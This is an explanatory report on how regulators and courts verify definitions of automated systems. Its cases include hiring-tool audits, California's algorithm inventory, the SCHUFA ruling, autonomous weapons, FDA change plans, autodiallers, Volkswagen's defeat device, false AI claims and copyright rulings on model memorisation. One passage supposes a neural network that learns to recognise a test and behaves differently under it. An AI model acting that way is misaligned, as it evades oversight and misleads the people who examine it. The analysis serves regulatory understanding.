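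City officials told the Comptroller that they saw no evidence of widespread violations. But they relied mainly on complaints, and rejected applicants rarely know how much weight a score carried. Timko and Schmidt report that the city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and agreed to use interviews, tool demonstrations and reviews of system documentation. The city declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

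That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas. Subpoenaing an employer's records of past hiring decisions would be more useful than watching a demonstration of the tool, which shows how it produces a score but not what recruiters do with that score.

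### California's inventory goes from none to six

California set a much lower threshold for covering its own agencies' systems. A 2023 law requires an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems", including those that "assist" human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. An agency therefore cannot leave a system off the list just because an employee makes the final decision.

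Even so, the California Department of Technology's first *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2025) reports that the department contacted 204 agencies, 198 responded, and none reported a high-risk system. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation, pointed out that the state used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend and had used predictive technology on unemployment claims. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the fraud detection system for those claims had paused benefits for 600,000 people around the end of 2020.

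A year later, three agencies reported six systems in use, and a fourth reported one in development. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes the six: three for prisoners and people on parole, two for university students, and one for detecting unemployment fraud. One of the prison systems is COMPAS, which KPBS says the state has used for at least a decade. The department attributed the increase to evaluating agencies' answers more thoroughly, including by meeting with them.

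That explanation suggests that the first result came from how agencies read the definition, since the law's wording had not required them to leave out COMPAS. But the new checks still depended on agencies reporting their own systems. The department describes interviewing the agencies that reported a high-risk system, initially ten, and seems to have accepted the answers of the other 165 agencies that submitted surveys.

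Six of the ten later withdrew their reports, which covered seven systems. The department agreed with every withdrawal, and most look reasonable. For example, one agency had reported a cybersecurity tool, and another had reported video surveillance software whose automated features it had switched off. The reasons show which words agencies use to place a system outside the law:

| System | Agency's main reasons for withdrawing it | What could verify them |
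|---|---|---|
| Traffic Mobility Insights | It informs transport research and affects no individual; its output is not "simplified" | Sample outputs and a list of uses |
| Vulnerable road user system | The same | The same |
| Legislative bill analysis | It affects no individual and has no simplified output that assists decisions | The same |
| Video surveillance software | The same, and the automated features are off | Configuration records |
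| Data analytics and modelling for rehabilitation services | It only compiles data, which the law exempts | Code and sample outputs |
| Health funding portal | It does not use machine learning, statistics, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility | Code and development records |

The state transport department wrote that its traffic system does not "replace or substantially assist" human decisions. The word "substantially" appears in New York City's definition but not in California's, so the department applied a weaker test than the law sets. Its other reasons for excluding the system probably still suffice. The rehabilitation department described a system called "Data Analytics and Modeling" as a mere compilation of data, but the law lists data analytics and statistical modelling among the techniques it covers. The name is a good reason to examine the system, though it does not prove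 the description wrong.

The Department of Technology also added its own distinction, asking agencies whether they used a simplified output for "immediate decision making" or a more complex output as part of a longer review. An agency could take this to mean that a careful human review removes a system from the inventory. The unemployment agency did not read it that way and listed its fraud detection system, even though staff review all the output.

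KPBS notes that the inventory also omits Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and the version of ChatGPT that California State University provides. A general assistant that drafts documents may well fall outside the definition. But one of the university's campuses tested a customised chatbot that helped identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications, and the inventory lists it as a discontinued high-risk system. Anyone with access to a general assistant could set up a similar screening tool with a page of instructions, and a yearly survey of software would probably miss it.

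### "Solely automated" decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

A California bill to stop state employees from using automated systems as the sole basis for decisions failed in May 2026. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has long had a similar rule. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions about them that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

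It seems that a company can easily avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each result. Companies can also split the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends it to a bank, which decides whether to lend. SCHUFA could therefore say that it makes no decision, and the bank could say that its decision is not automated.

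The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this division in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Treating the score as mere preparation would risk circumvention, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

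The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a token human reviewer, but it provides no measure of "strongly". The Court relied on the German court's description of the facts and did not analyse lending records. Under that description, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes. It is unclear whether a refusal rate of 80% would be enough.

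A bank's records could help show how strongly it relies on the score. Suppose the bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. Those applicants might also have low incomes, and the bank might have refused them for that reason, so an examiner should compare them with applicants who have similar incomes and debts but higher scores. If the bank refuses only 150 of 1,000 such applicants, the score probably explains the difference. SCHUFA does not hold these records, so whether the law covers its score depends on facts that only its customers can document.

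A pending Bulgarian case may clarify how much human checking is enough. In a dispute between two insurers, an expert used software the expert had not written to prepare a report for the court. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes ten questions about the case, mostly under the AI Act. Several concern whether it is enough for the expert to check the result against professional experience, or to adjust the software's default settings. EU Law Radar suggests applying the SCHUFA test by asking whether the court draws strongly on the software's output, in which case the expert's signature proves very little.

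Legislators have since tried to describe meaningful human involvement directly. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions. A company's use of the technology is not covered if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision. Companies already using covered technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

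The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. The draft clarified that a company may automate a decision it needs for a contract even if a human could have made it, but it kept the word "solely".

These differences in wording would matter a great deal for a recruiter who reads every score and nearly always follows it:

| Rule | Would it cover the scoring tool? |
|---|---|
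| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yes, if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter |
| California's inventory | Yes, if the employer is a state agency, because the tool assists the decision |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably, if the recruiter draws strongly on the score |
| California's privacy regulations | No, if the recruiter understands the score, analyses it with other information and can depart from it |

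### What logs can show about human involvement

Many systems keep *operational logs*, which record what the system recommended, who saw the recommendation and what they did next. One of California's parole tools is an example of how useful these logs could be. It recommends how severely to respond to a parole violation. A parole agent who chooses a different response must identify factors that justify it, and the corrections department monitors these departures in an "Override/Underride Report".

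The simplest statistic from such a log is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that people reject. The inventory doesn't include this rate for the parole tool. A rate of 1%, for example, could mean that agents approve recommendations automatically, or that the tool recommends what experienced agents would have chosen anyway.

An experiment could separate these explanations. The department could hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases, let agents decide, and compare the results:

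influence = agreement when agents see the recommendation − agreement when they do not

If agents agree with the tool in 99% of cases when they see its recommendation and in 78% when they don't, seeing the recommendation changes about 21% of decisions, provided it never pushes an agent away from the recommended response. This comparison comes closer than an override rate to measuring what the legal tests are about. But somebody has to set up the experiment in advance, and an authority cannot reconstruct it from old logs.

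Override rates can also leave out the people a tool affects most. Suppose hiring software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants, and recruiters carefully review the other 100 and overrule the software on 30. The employer can truthfully report an override rate of 30% among reviewed applications, but the rate for all applicants is 3%, and no human considered 90% of them. New York City's rule addresses part of this problem with an example in which software that screens CVs at an early stage needs an audit even though people make the final hiring decision.

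Another of California's systems gives prisoners a risk score from 1 to 5 based on facts such as age, gender and criminal record. Those who score 5 cannot join certain community re-entry programmes. The corrections department says it cannot change an automated score, and a prisoner who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal history. The presence of prison staff is therefore poor evidence that anyone used judgement in excluding a prisoner.

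Review times can expose the clearest cases of cursory review. A recruiter who approves a rejection four seconds after opening a six-page application has not read it. A long review time proves less, since the recruiter might have left the page open while doing something else. If regulators relied on review times or override rates, employers could delay the approval button or ask recruiters to overrule a few recommendations each week.

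Collecting logs from more than one party would help. Most employers rent hiring tools from vendors, as Wright and colleagues note, and a vendor's server may have its own record of when recruiters opened an application and what they clicked. An employer could not easily alter both copies. But Local Law 144 places duties only on employers and employment agencies.

The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. An employer that has concluded its tool is not an AI system will have no such duty.

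### Weapons that act "without further intervention"

Military definitions of autonomy also depend on human involvement, but they are based on what a weapon can do. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons whose operators can stop an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

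Because the definition depends on capability, a commander cannot exempt a weapon by promising to supervise it closely. This avoids the main weakness of New York City's rule. An inspector has to find out what the software allows, rather than how people behave in practice.

In 2025, a group of government experts under a UN weapons convention discussed a draft text that used a similar idea. It described weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to write the rules, and the governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding.

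Verifying such rules would be hard because much of the difference between the two kinds of weapon can be software. Imagine a drone that recognises vehicles, shows one to its operator and waits for approval before attacking. Its program contains a step like this:

if a target is recognised and the operator approves, attack

Suppose a drone needs an operator's approval to attack. A software update that removes this requirement turns it into an autonomous weapon without changing its camera, engine or explosive. An inspector who examined the drone on Monday could not know about an update on Tuesday, and an army could install the update on thousands of drones at once. Inspectors who count missiles have an easier task because missile silos can't be built overnight.

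Inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved software and check later whether the drones still run it. They would need to return with little warning and be sure that the drones were reporting the software they actually run. The army would have to accept inspections of equipment whose design it wants to keep secret. Even then, a matching fingerprint would show only what was installed on the day of the visit.

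Logs of each attack could show whether an operator had approved it, but they may not be recoverable. Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between operator and drone, and a drone that loses its link may also be unable to send its log. If it then destroys itself in the attack, the log is destroyed too.

The US directive's internal rules require further testing after changes to a system. This testing can catch an update that accidentally makes a weapon less safe, but it gives other countries no assurance about updates the US makes on purpose.

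### Medical software that changes after approval

Medical device regulators have a much easier job, because manufacturers need permission to sell a device and must keep records of changes to it. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished *locked* algorithms from *adaptive* ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might produce a different result next year.

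An examiner can usually resubmit the same scans to check whether image-classification software has changed, but this test can mislead with generative AI. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed its weights, so the examiner needs to compare the system's files instead.

Developers of locked software also want to improve it. Under a law that Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that the plan contain:

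1. a description of the planned changes;
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. It generally has to apply again for a significant change outside the plan.

Suppose the FDA has approved software that looks for tumours in scans, with a plan that allows retraining on new scans. Each new version must find at least 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans and correctly clear at least 85% of the healthy ones:

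| Version | Tumours found | Healthy scans cleared | Within the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (approved) | 91% | 87% | – |
| 1.1 | 93% | 86% | Yes |
| 1.2 | 95% | 81% | No |

An inspector can check the fingerprint of the software in a hospital against the manufacturer's version records, then run the test scans again, and both checks give clear results. The inspector does not need to know how the network recognises a tumour or decide what "adaptive" means, because the plan replaces that word with a list of permitted changes and limits.

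The approach depends on having an approved version to compare with. It works less well for software that sends its data to a general-purpose model run by another company, because that company might update the model without telling the device manufacturer. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by requiring a fixed version in its contract. Repeated tests may reveal a change, but probably not one that affects only rare cases.

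Software can also become less accurate without changing. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces sharper images, a locked algorithm may start to make more mistakes. Version records would correctly show that nobody had altered the algorithm, so a regulator concerned with patient safety also has to monitor its results.

The AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. If the provider planned a change, had it assessed at the start and described it in the technical documentation, the change does not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. An authority could verify this in much the same way as the FDA if the description is as specific as the limits in the tumour example. It could not do so if the provider wrote only that the system "may improve over time".

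## Older rules about internal working: diallers, engines and claims of automation

The FDA can compare a medical device with the version it approved. Most examiners have no approved version to compare against and must prove how a machine works from whatever evidence they can get. US courts and regulators have had to do this for telephone diallers, diesel engines and gambling machines. These cases show which evidence worked and how companies redesigned products to stay outside a definition.

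### Diallers with a number generator

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls and texts to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler. Equipment qualifies if it has the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. A sequential generator might produce 555-0101, then 555-0102. In 1991 telemarketers used such machines to reach people whose numbers they did not have. Companies now mostly work from lists of customers or likely buyers.

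This is a mechanism-based test, because a phone rings the same way whether its number came from a generator or a list. Recipients can claim $500 for each unlawful call or text. A company that sends a million texts without consent could owe $500 million if its equipment is an autodialler, and nothing under this rule if it isn't.

The lower courts disagreed about whether the words about a generator apply to "store" as well as "produce". In a 2018 case about a gym's promotional texts, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied them only to "produce". Under that reading, a device qualifies if it can store numbers and dial them automatically, as Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA's Definition of Autodialer* (2021) explains. The Second and Sixth Circuits took a similar view in 2020, while the Third, Seventh and Eleventh required a generator. The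 same texting program could therefore count as an autodialler in New York but not in Chicago.

The US Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid kept receiving texts about logins to a Facebook account, although he had never had one. The Court ruled that, to count as an autodialler, a device must use a random or sequential number generator either to store numbers or to produce them, which Facebook's system did not do. It relied on the statute's grammar and on Congress's concern that random dialling could reach emergency lines and sequential dialling could tie up all of an organisation's lines at once. Duguid's reading would also have covered virtually every modern mobile phone, since these store and dial numbers.

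Duguid objected that number generators would soon be out of date. The Court answered that even if he was right, it could not rewrite the statute to fit modern technology. The dispute was about what the statute's words meant, so nobody had to inspect Facebook's code to decide the case. Levenson (2021), in *Supreme Court Sides with Facebook and Limits Federal Robocall Ban*, expected the ruling to reduce class actions significantly.

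Some plaintiffs then pointed to generators elsewhere in the software. In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the plaintiff argued that an insurance seller's program used one to decide the order in which it contacted people on a list. Under that reading, a company could have fallen under the law just for shuffling its list. The Ninth Circuit rejected it and held that the generator must create the telephone numbers themselves.

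### The human click and the meaning of "capacity"

Before 2021, companies could not be sure that dialling from a list was legally safe, so some bought systems in which a person starts every call. The software chooses a number and shows it to an employee, who clicks to dial it, and a different employee talks to whoever answers. The first employee may do nothing else all day, and the person called cannot tell that anyone clicked.

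Courts disagreed about whether a system was still an autodialler if a person had to click to start it. In *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit decided that Hilton's system was not automatic, because an employee had to launch each call. In *Duran v. La Boom Disco* (2020), the Second Circuit held that a nightclub's texting programs were autodiallers even though someone had to press "send". One click at the nightclub could send a whole batch of texts, so the facts differed, but both courts had to decide how much human involvement takes a system outside the law, and neither had a measure for it. After *Duguid*, a company that calls only from a list has much less need to have an employee click to start calls, at least under the federal definition.

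Expert evidence mattered most in interpreting the word "capacity". In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, interpreted it to include functions that a device could gain later, for instance through new software. A federal appeals court set this interpretation aside in 2018, partly because it would have classed every smartphone as an autodialler.

Later that year, the Third Circuit decided *Dominguez v. Yahoo*. The plaintiff's phone number had once belonged to a Yahoo user, and he had received about 27,800 unwanted texts. His experts argued that Yahoo's system was an autodialler, but the court found that they had not explained how it could generate random telephone numbers, and Yahoo won without a trial.

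The court was right to demand this explanation. A programmer can make almost any computer generate random numbers by adding a line or two of code, so an expert who may count what a system could do after changes will nearly always find that it has the capacity. To show what the system can do now, the expert has to examine the installed program and its settings, which usually requires the defendant's cooperation or a court order.

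The same statute restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and this rule has held up much better than the definition of an autodialler. Recipients can hear such a voice and save the voicemail, and a company cannot avoid the rule by replacing its number generator with a list. In 2024 the FCC confirmed that the rule covers voices generated by AI.

Florida adopted a broader definition in 2021 that covered automated systems for the "selection or dialing" of numbers. Two years later it changed "or" to "and", which made it easier for a company to avoid the law by having a person do one of the two steps.

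### Defeat devices: an element of design

Emissions law defines a *defeat device* by both its design and its effect. The US rules cover "any element of design" that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to change how the emission controls work. Such an element is a defeat device if it makes those controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions, for example if the vehicle needs the device to prevent damage or an accident. The EU's definition is very similar.

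A device can meet this definition without recognising an emissions test, although the best-known ones did. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example. From 1991 to 1995, some Cadillacs used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, and this raised their carbon monoxide emissions. Tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

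Regulators test a car in place on rollers, with a driver following a published schedule of speeds. In spring 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

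These tests gave strong evidence of excess emissions but did not identify the cause, which could have been a faulty part. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator retested the cars and found that emissions were still too high. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results, and in September 2015 it admitted using a defeat device.

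The admission therefore came before the published analysis of the *firmware*, the software stored in the engine's control unit. Lange and Domke were among the first to explain publicly how the device worked, in their December 2015 talk *The exhaust emissions scandal Dieselgate*. Contag's team, which included Domke, then studied it in much more detail.

### How the software recognised a test

The engine software measured how long the car had been driving, t, and how far it had gone, d. It then compared the distance with pairs of curves, most of which followed a known emissions test:

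lower(t) ≤ d ≤ upper(t)

The software treated the car as under test until it had strayed outside every pair of curves. For example, the main US test covers 17.77 km in about 31 minutes, so a car that has gone 20 km in ten minutes cannot be following it. The technical documents called this check an "acoustic condition". Once the car no longer matched any test, the software switched to settings for normal driving, with weaker emission controls. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road.

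Contag and colleagues found an extra check in four versions of the firmware from December 2014, when California was already investigating. For some of the curves, the software also ruled out a test if the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees for over a second, since a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

To look for the device in many cars, the researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff. It examines a firmware file without running it, in four steps:

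1. It translates the file into readable machine instructions.
2. It finds the standard function that looks up a value on a curve.
3. It looks for two uses of this function that take the same time as input, read different curves, and feed into one check of whether a distance lies between them.
4. It extracts the curves and compares them with published emissions tests.

| Firmware files | Number |
|---|---|
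| Put through CurveDiff | 963 |
| Successfully analysed | 924 |
| Found to contain a potential defeat device | 406 |
| With at least one pair of curves switched on | 333 |
| In which the device demonstrably affected exhaust recirculation | 247 |

Exhaust recirculation sends some exhaust gas back into the engine, which reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot. The count of 247 files is a minimum, because the researchers checked only this one emission control automatically. Analysing a file took less than two minutes on average.

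The finding that 44% of the files contained a device does not show how common the device was on the road, because the files were not a random sample. They came from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from enthusiasts who modify engines. The researchers also relied on leaked technical documents that they could not guarantee were authentic, although they checked key parts against the code. They reviewed some of the detected devices by hand but give no error rate.

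CurveDiff also finds only devices that work like Volkswagen's. The researchers had to find a different kind in the Fiat 500X by hand. One of the car's emission controls traps nitrogen oxides and must regularly clean itself. The software had one set of rules for this cleaning during official tests and another for "real driving". The rules for tests stopped applying 1,600 seconds (just under 27 minutes) after the engine started, which is about the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test, and a timer does not strictly detect one. But the legal definition covers "any other parameter", which can include time, so a car can fall under it without detecting a test.

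### Why engine firmware can be read

People wrote the engine's software as a series of separate steps, and the documents named its functions and settings. The researchers could find the step that compared distances, follow its result to the emission controls, and read the stored values that switched it on. They also knew what to look for, because the emissions tests were public.

A neural network that had learned to recognise a test would probably have no separate step for doing so. The calculation could be spread over millions of unnamed weights, and several explanations might fit it equally well, as Méloux and colleagues found even in tiny networks. An examiner might still show that the network behaves differently under test, but would find it much harder to identify the "element of design" responsible.

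Legal responsibility for a mechanism can be unclear even when the code is readable. Bosch wrote the engine software, and the carmakers adjusted it by setting values. Contag's team found no evidence that carmakers had written any of the code. In 73 of the 406 files, every pair of curves was switched off, so an examiner who read the code but not the settings would have wrongly concluded that those versions used the curves.

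After the scandal, Volkswagen issued a software update that kept exhaust recirculation fully working only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33°C and the car was below 1,000 metres. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this also met the definition of a defeat device, because colder weather is normal in much of the EU. The court accepted engine protection as a justification only where there was an immediate risk of damage or accident, and not if the device would have to operate for most of the year.

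### When people do the work credited to AI

A company has a reason to deny that its product uses AI if it wants to avoid the AI Act, but a reason to claim that it does if it is looking for investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has brought several cases over false claims about AI, and in two of them the central question was how much of the work people were doing.

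Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a product that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The company said the product eliminated human order taking, and reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version to use Presto's own technology turned speech into text, but workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

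Presto had counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not by its own off-site workers, so it could report a rate above 95% even when people were entering every order. In January 2023 an executive warned colleagues that Presto was giving investors this figure without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the law again but imposed no fine, after considering its poor finances and its cooperation. Restaurant Dive reported that Presto has since announced a version without off-site workers, which hands an order to restaurant staff only when the software cannot complete it.

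In the second case, Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, said that the app used AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In February 2020 an investor asked how often a person had to step in. Saniger replied that automation succeeded in 93% to 97% of cases, and in more than 99% on the sites Nate's users visited most. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that contract workers were placing virtually all the orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told Saniger in an internal message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

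Prosecutors also charged Saniger with securities and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he used hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre and restricted access to a dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Nate raised more than $40 million.

Saniger pleaded not guilty, and none of the allegations has been proved. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, his case is the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement. In June 2026 both proceedings were still at an early stage. Pretrial motions in the criminal case were due that September, and a hearing on its progress was set for 5 November.

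### Why operating records worked better than a demonstration

An employee of one of Nate's investors tried the app before investing, and the purchase went through. Engineers allegedly stood by during demonstrations to complete orders by hand, and Saniger gave them the email addresses of potential investors so that workers could process their orders quickly. Nate's staff could therefore recognise who was testing the app, much as Volkswagen's software recognised when a car was being tested. In both cases, an outsider who saw only the test result would have reached the wrong conclusion.

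A false claim of automation is much harder to reconcile with staffing records. Suppose a service handles 10,000 orders a day and a person needs three minutes for each. Handling them all by hand would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. If software completes 95% of the orders alone, the company needs only about three shifts. An investigator could compare these figures with the payroll or a contractor's invoices without reading any code.

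This check works because the claims were about how much work people did. It would be much less useful for Local Law 144, New York City's rule on hiring tools, where a recruiter is certainly involved and the question is how much a score influences them.

The Nate case also involves a dispute about how the automation worked. From the autumn of 2021, "bots" completed a significant share of purchases, but the SEC alleges that they were much less advanced than the AI Saniger had described. According to the complaint, they could handle only websites on which they had been "specifically trained". If "trained" refers to machine learning, the bots might well be an AI system under the EU's definition. The distinction between bots and AI matters little for the earlier period, when the alleged automation rate was close to zero.

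An authority enforcing the AI Act should be careful with sales material for the same reason. An official who relied on Nate's presentation to investors would have wrongly classified a call centre as an AI system. If a company tells investors that it uses neural networks but tells the authority that it uses fixed rules, the false statement may be the one it made to investors.

### Bingo machines that look like slot machines

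US law on tribal gambling distinguishes between machines that can look almost the same to a player. Under the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988, tribes may offer bingo with electronic aids without an agreement with the state. Slot machines and electronic copies of other games of chance do require such an agreement, which often obliges the tribe to share revenue.

Manufacturers responded with machines whose spinning reels only display the result of a bingo draw shared by several players. An examiner with the code can check whether a prize depends on the shared draw or on a random number generator inside one machine.

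Federal rules require a laboratory to test these bingo systems against technical standards before a tribe uses them. The manufacturer must also provide a way to verify the installed software. The laboratory's report alone does not settle whether a game is legally bingo, and courts have decided some disputed cases. But the laboratory has access to the system before anyone plays it, and the manufacturer cannot sell it without cooperating.

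### Which definitions survived redesign

| Dispute | Main evidence | Who had access | What happened after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autodiallers | Statutory wording; testimony about the software | The company, and experts during a lawsuit | Systems that dial from lists fell outside the definition |
| Defeat devices | Road tests, an admission, then firmware | Anyone with a car; researchers who obtained the files | The definition still covered the new temperature limits |
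| Presto and Nate | Internal messages, staffing and automation records | The company, then investigators | A later version could not make earlier claims true |
| Bingo machines | Laboratory tests of the system | The laboratory, before use | The definition remained, but machines on either side of it came to look alike |

The defeat-device rule lasted because it describes the mechanism broadly and also requires an effect. A carmaker can replace a speed sensor with a timer or a thermometer, but the result is still a defeat device if it weakens emission controls in normal driving. The autodialler rule names one component, so companies could remove it and keep calling.

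The first part of the broader definition covers many ordinary features, because engines need to respond to temperature and speed for legitimate reasons. Regulators and carmakers then have to argue about whether a particular feature is necessary to protect the engine, and the carmaker is usually best placed to supply the engineering evidence this requires.

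## Court cases on what a trained model contains

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a trained model contained copyrighted works, and they reached opposite results. A song or a photograph has no separate place in a neural network where an examiner could look for it, as a defeat device does in engine software. Any trace of it consists of small changes to a great many weights.

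Whether a trained model contains copies of protected works matters because copying such works normally requires permission. If the weights contain a copy of a song, a company could infringe copyright just by installing the model on a server, even if no user ever asks for the song. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, but US courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy.

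### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA argued that the models had *memorised* the lyrics, meaning that training had fixed them in the weights so that the models could reproduce them. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests.

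EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The Munich court therefore asked whether the model held the lyrics in a form from which someone could make them perceptible again, rather than looking for a readable text file inside it. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in both models.

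The main evidence was a comparison between the lyrics and ChatGPT's answers. The court considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and it did not require anyone to show which weights held which song. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes a second kind of evidence, the probabilities the model assigned to each next token of the lyrics, which were "often close to 100%".

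OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted this argument for assembling the training data but not for the lyrics memorised in the model, because they no longer served any analysis. OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for what they made the chatbot produce, but the court held OpenAI responsible because it had developed the models and offered them to the public.

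Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA won an injunction, a right to information and damages. GEMA lost a smaller claim that ChatGPT had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters. The judgment is not final, and Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* describes as surprising the judges' decision not to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

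### Photographs in Stable Diffusion

In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images originally claimed that Stability AI had used millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. That left a claim under a rule against importing an "infringing copy" of a work, which Getty applied to the finished model.

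The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could fall under the import rule. It then held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty did not dispute that the weights stored none of its photographs. It argued that the model was still an infringing copy if Stability would have infringed copyright by making it in Britain.

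| | GEMA v OpenAI (Munich) | Getty Images v Stability AI (London) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Do the weights reproduce the lyrics? | Is the imported model an "infringing copy"? |
| Evidence about the weights | Lyrics in the outputs; very high token probabilities | Both sides accepted that the weights did not store the photographs |
| Finding | Yes | No |
| Appeal | Pending at the Higher Regional Court | The High Court gave permission in December 2025 |

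Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the facts and the parties' arguments. GEMA picked nine texts and showed that the model reproduced them. Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion does not store its images, so the London judge never had to decide whether successful extraction shows that a model stores a work. Extracting images would also have been harder for Getty. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with an early version of Stable Diffusion, using captions of pictures that appeared many times in the training data, and recovered only about a hundred near-copies.

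The two courts also differed on the law. The London judge described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training, and treated that as a reason they were not a copy. The Munich judges thought learned patterns could be a copy if they were strong enough to reproduce the lyrics. The courts might therefore have disagreed even if they had seen the same evidence.

Getty won a small part of its case. The court found limited trade mark infringement because some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced images with Getty's watermark. The watermarks are good evidence that Getty's pictures were in the training data, but they don't show that the model could reproduce any particular photograph.

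### Melodies in Suno

The Munich court went further in 2026, in a case about music that GEMA brought against Suno, whose model generates songs. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, GEMA gave the model only the lyrics, a style and a title for each of six works, and nothing about the melody, harmony or rhythm. When the outputs resembled the originals, GEMA argued that the resemblance could only have come from the model.

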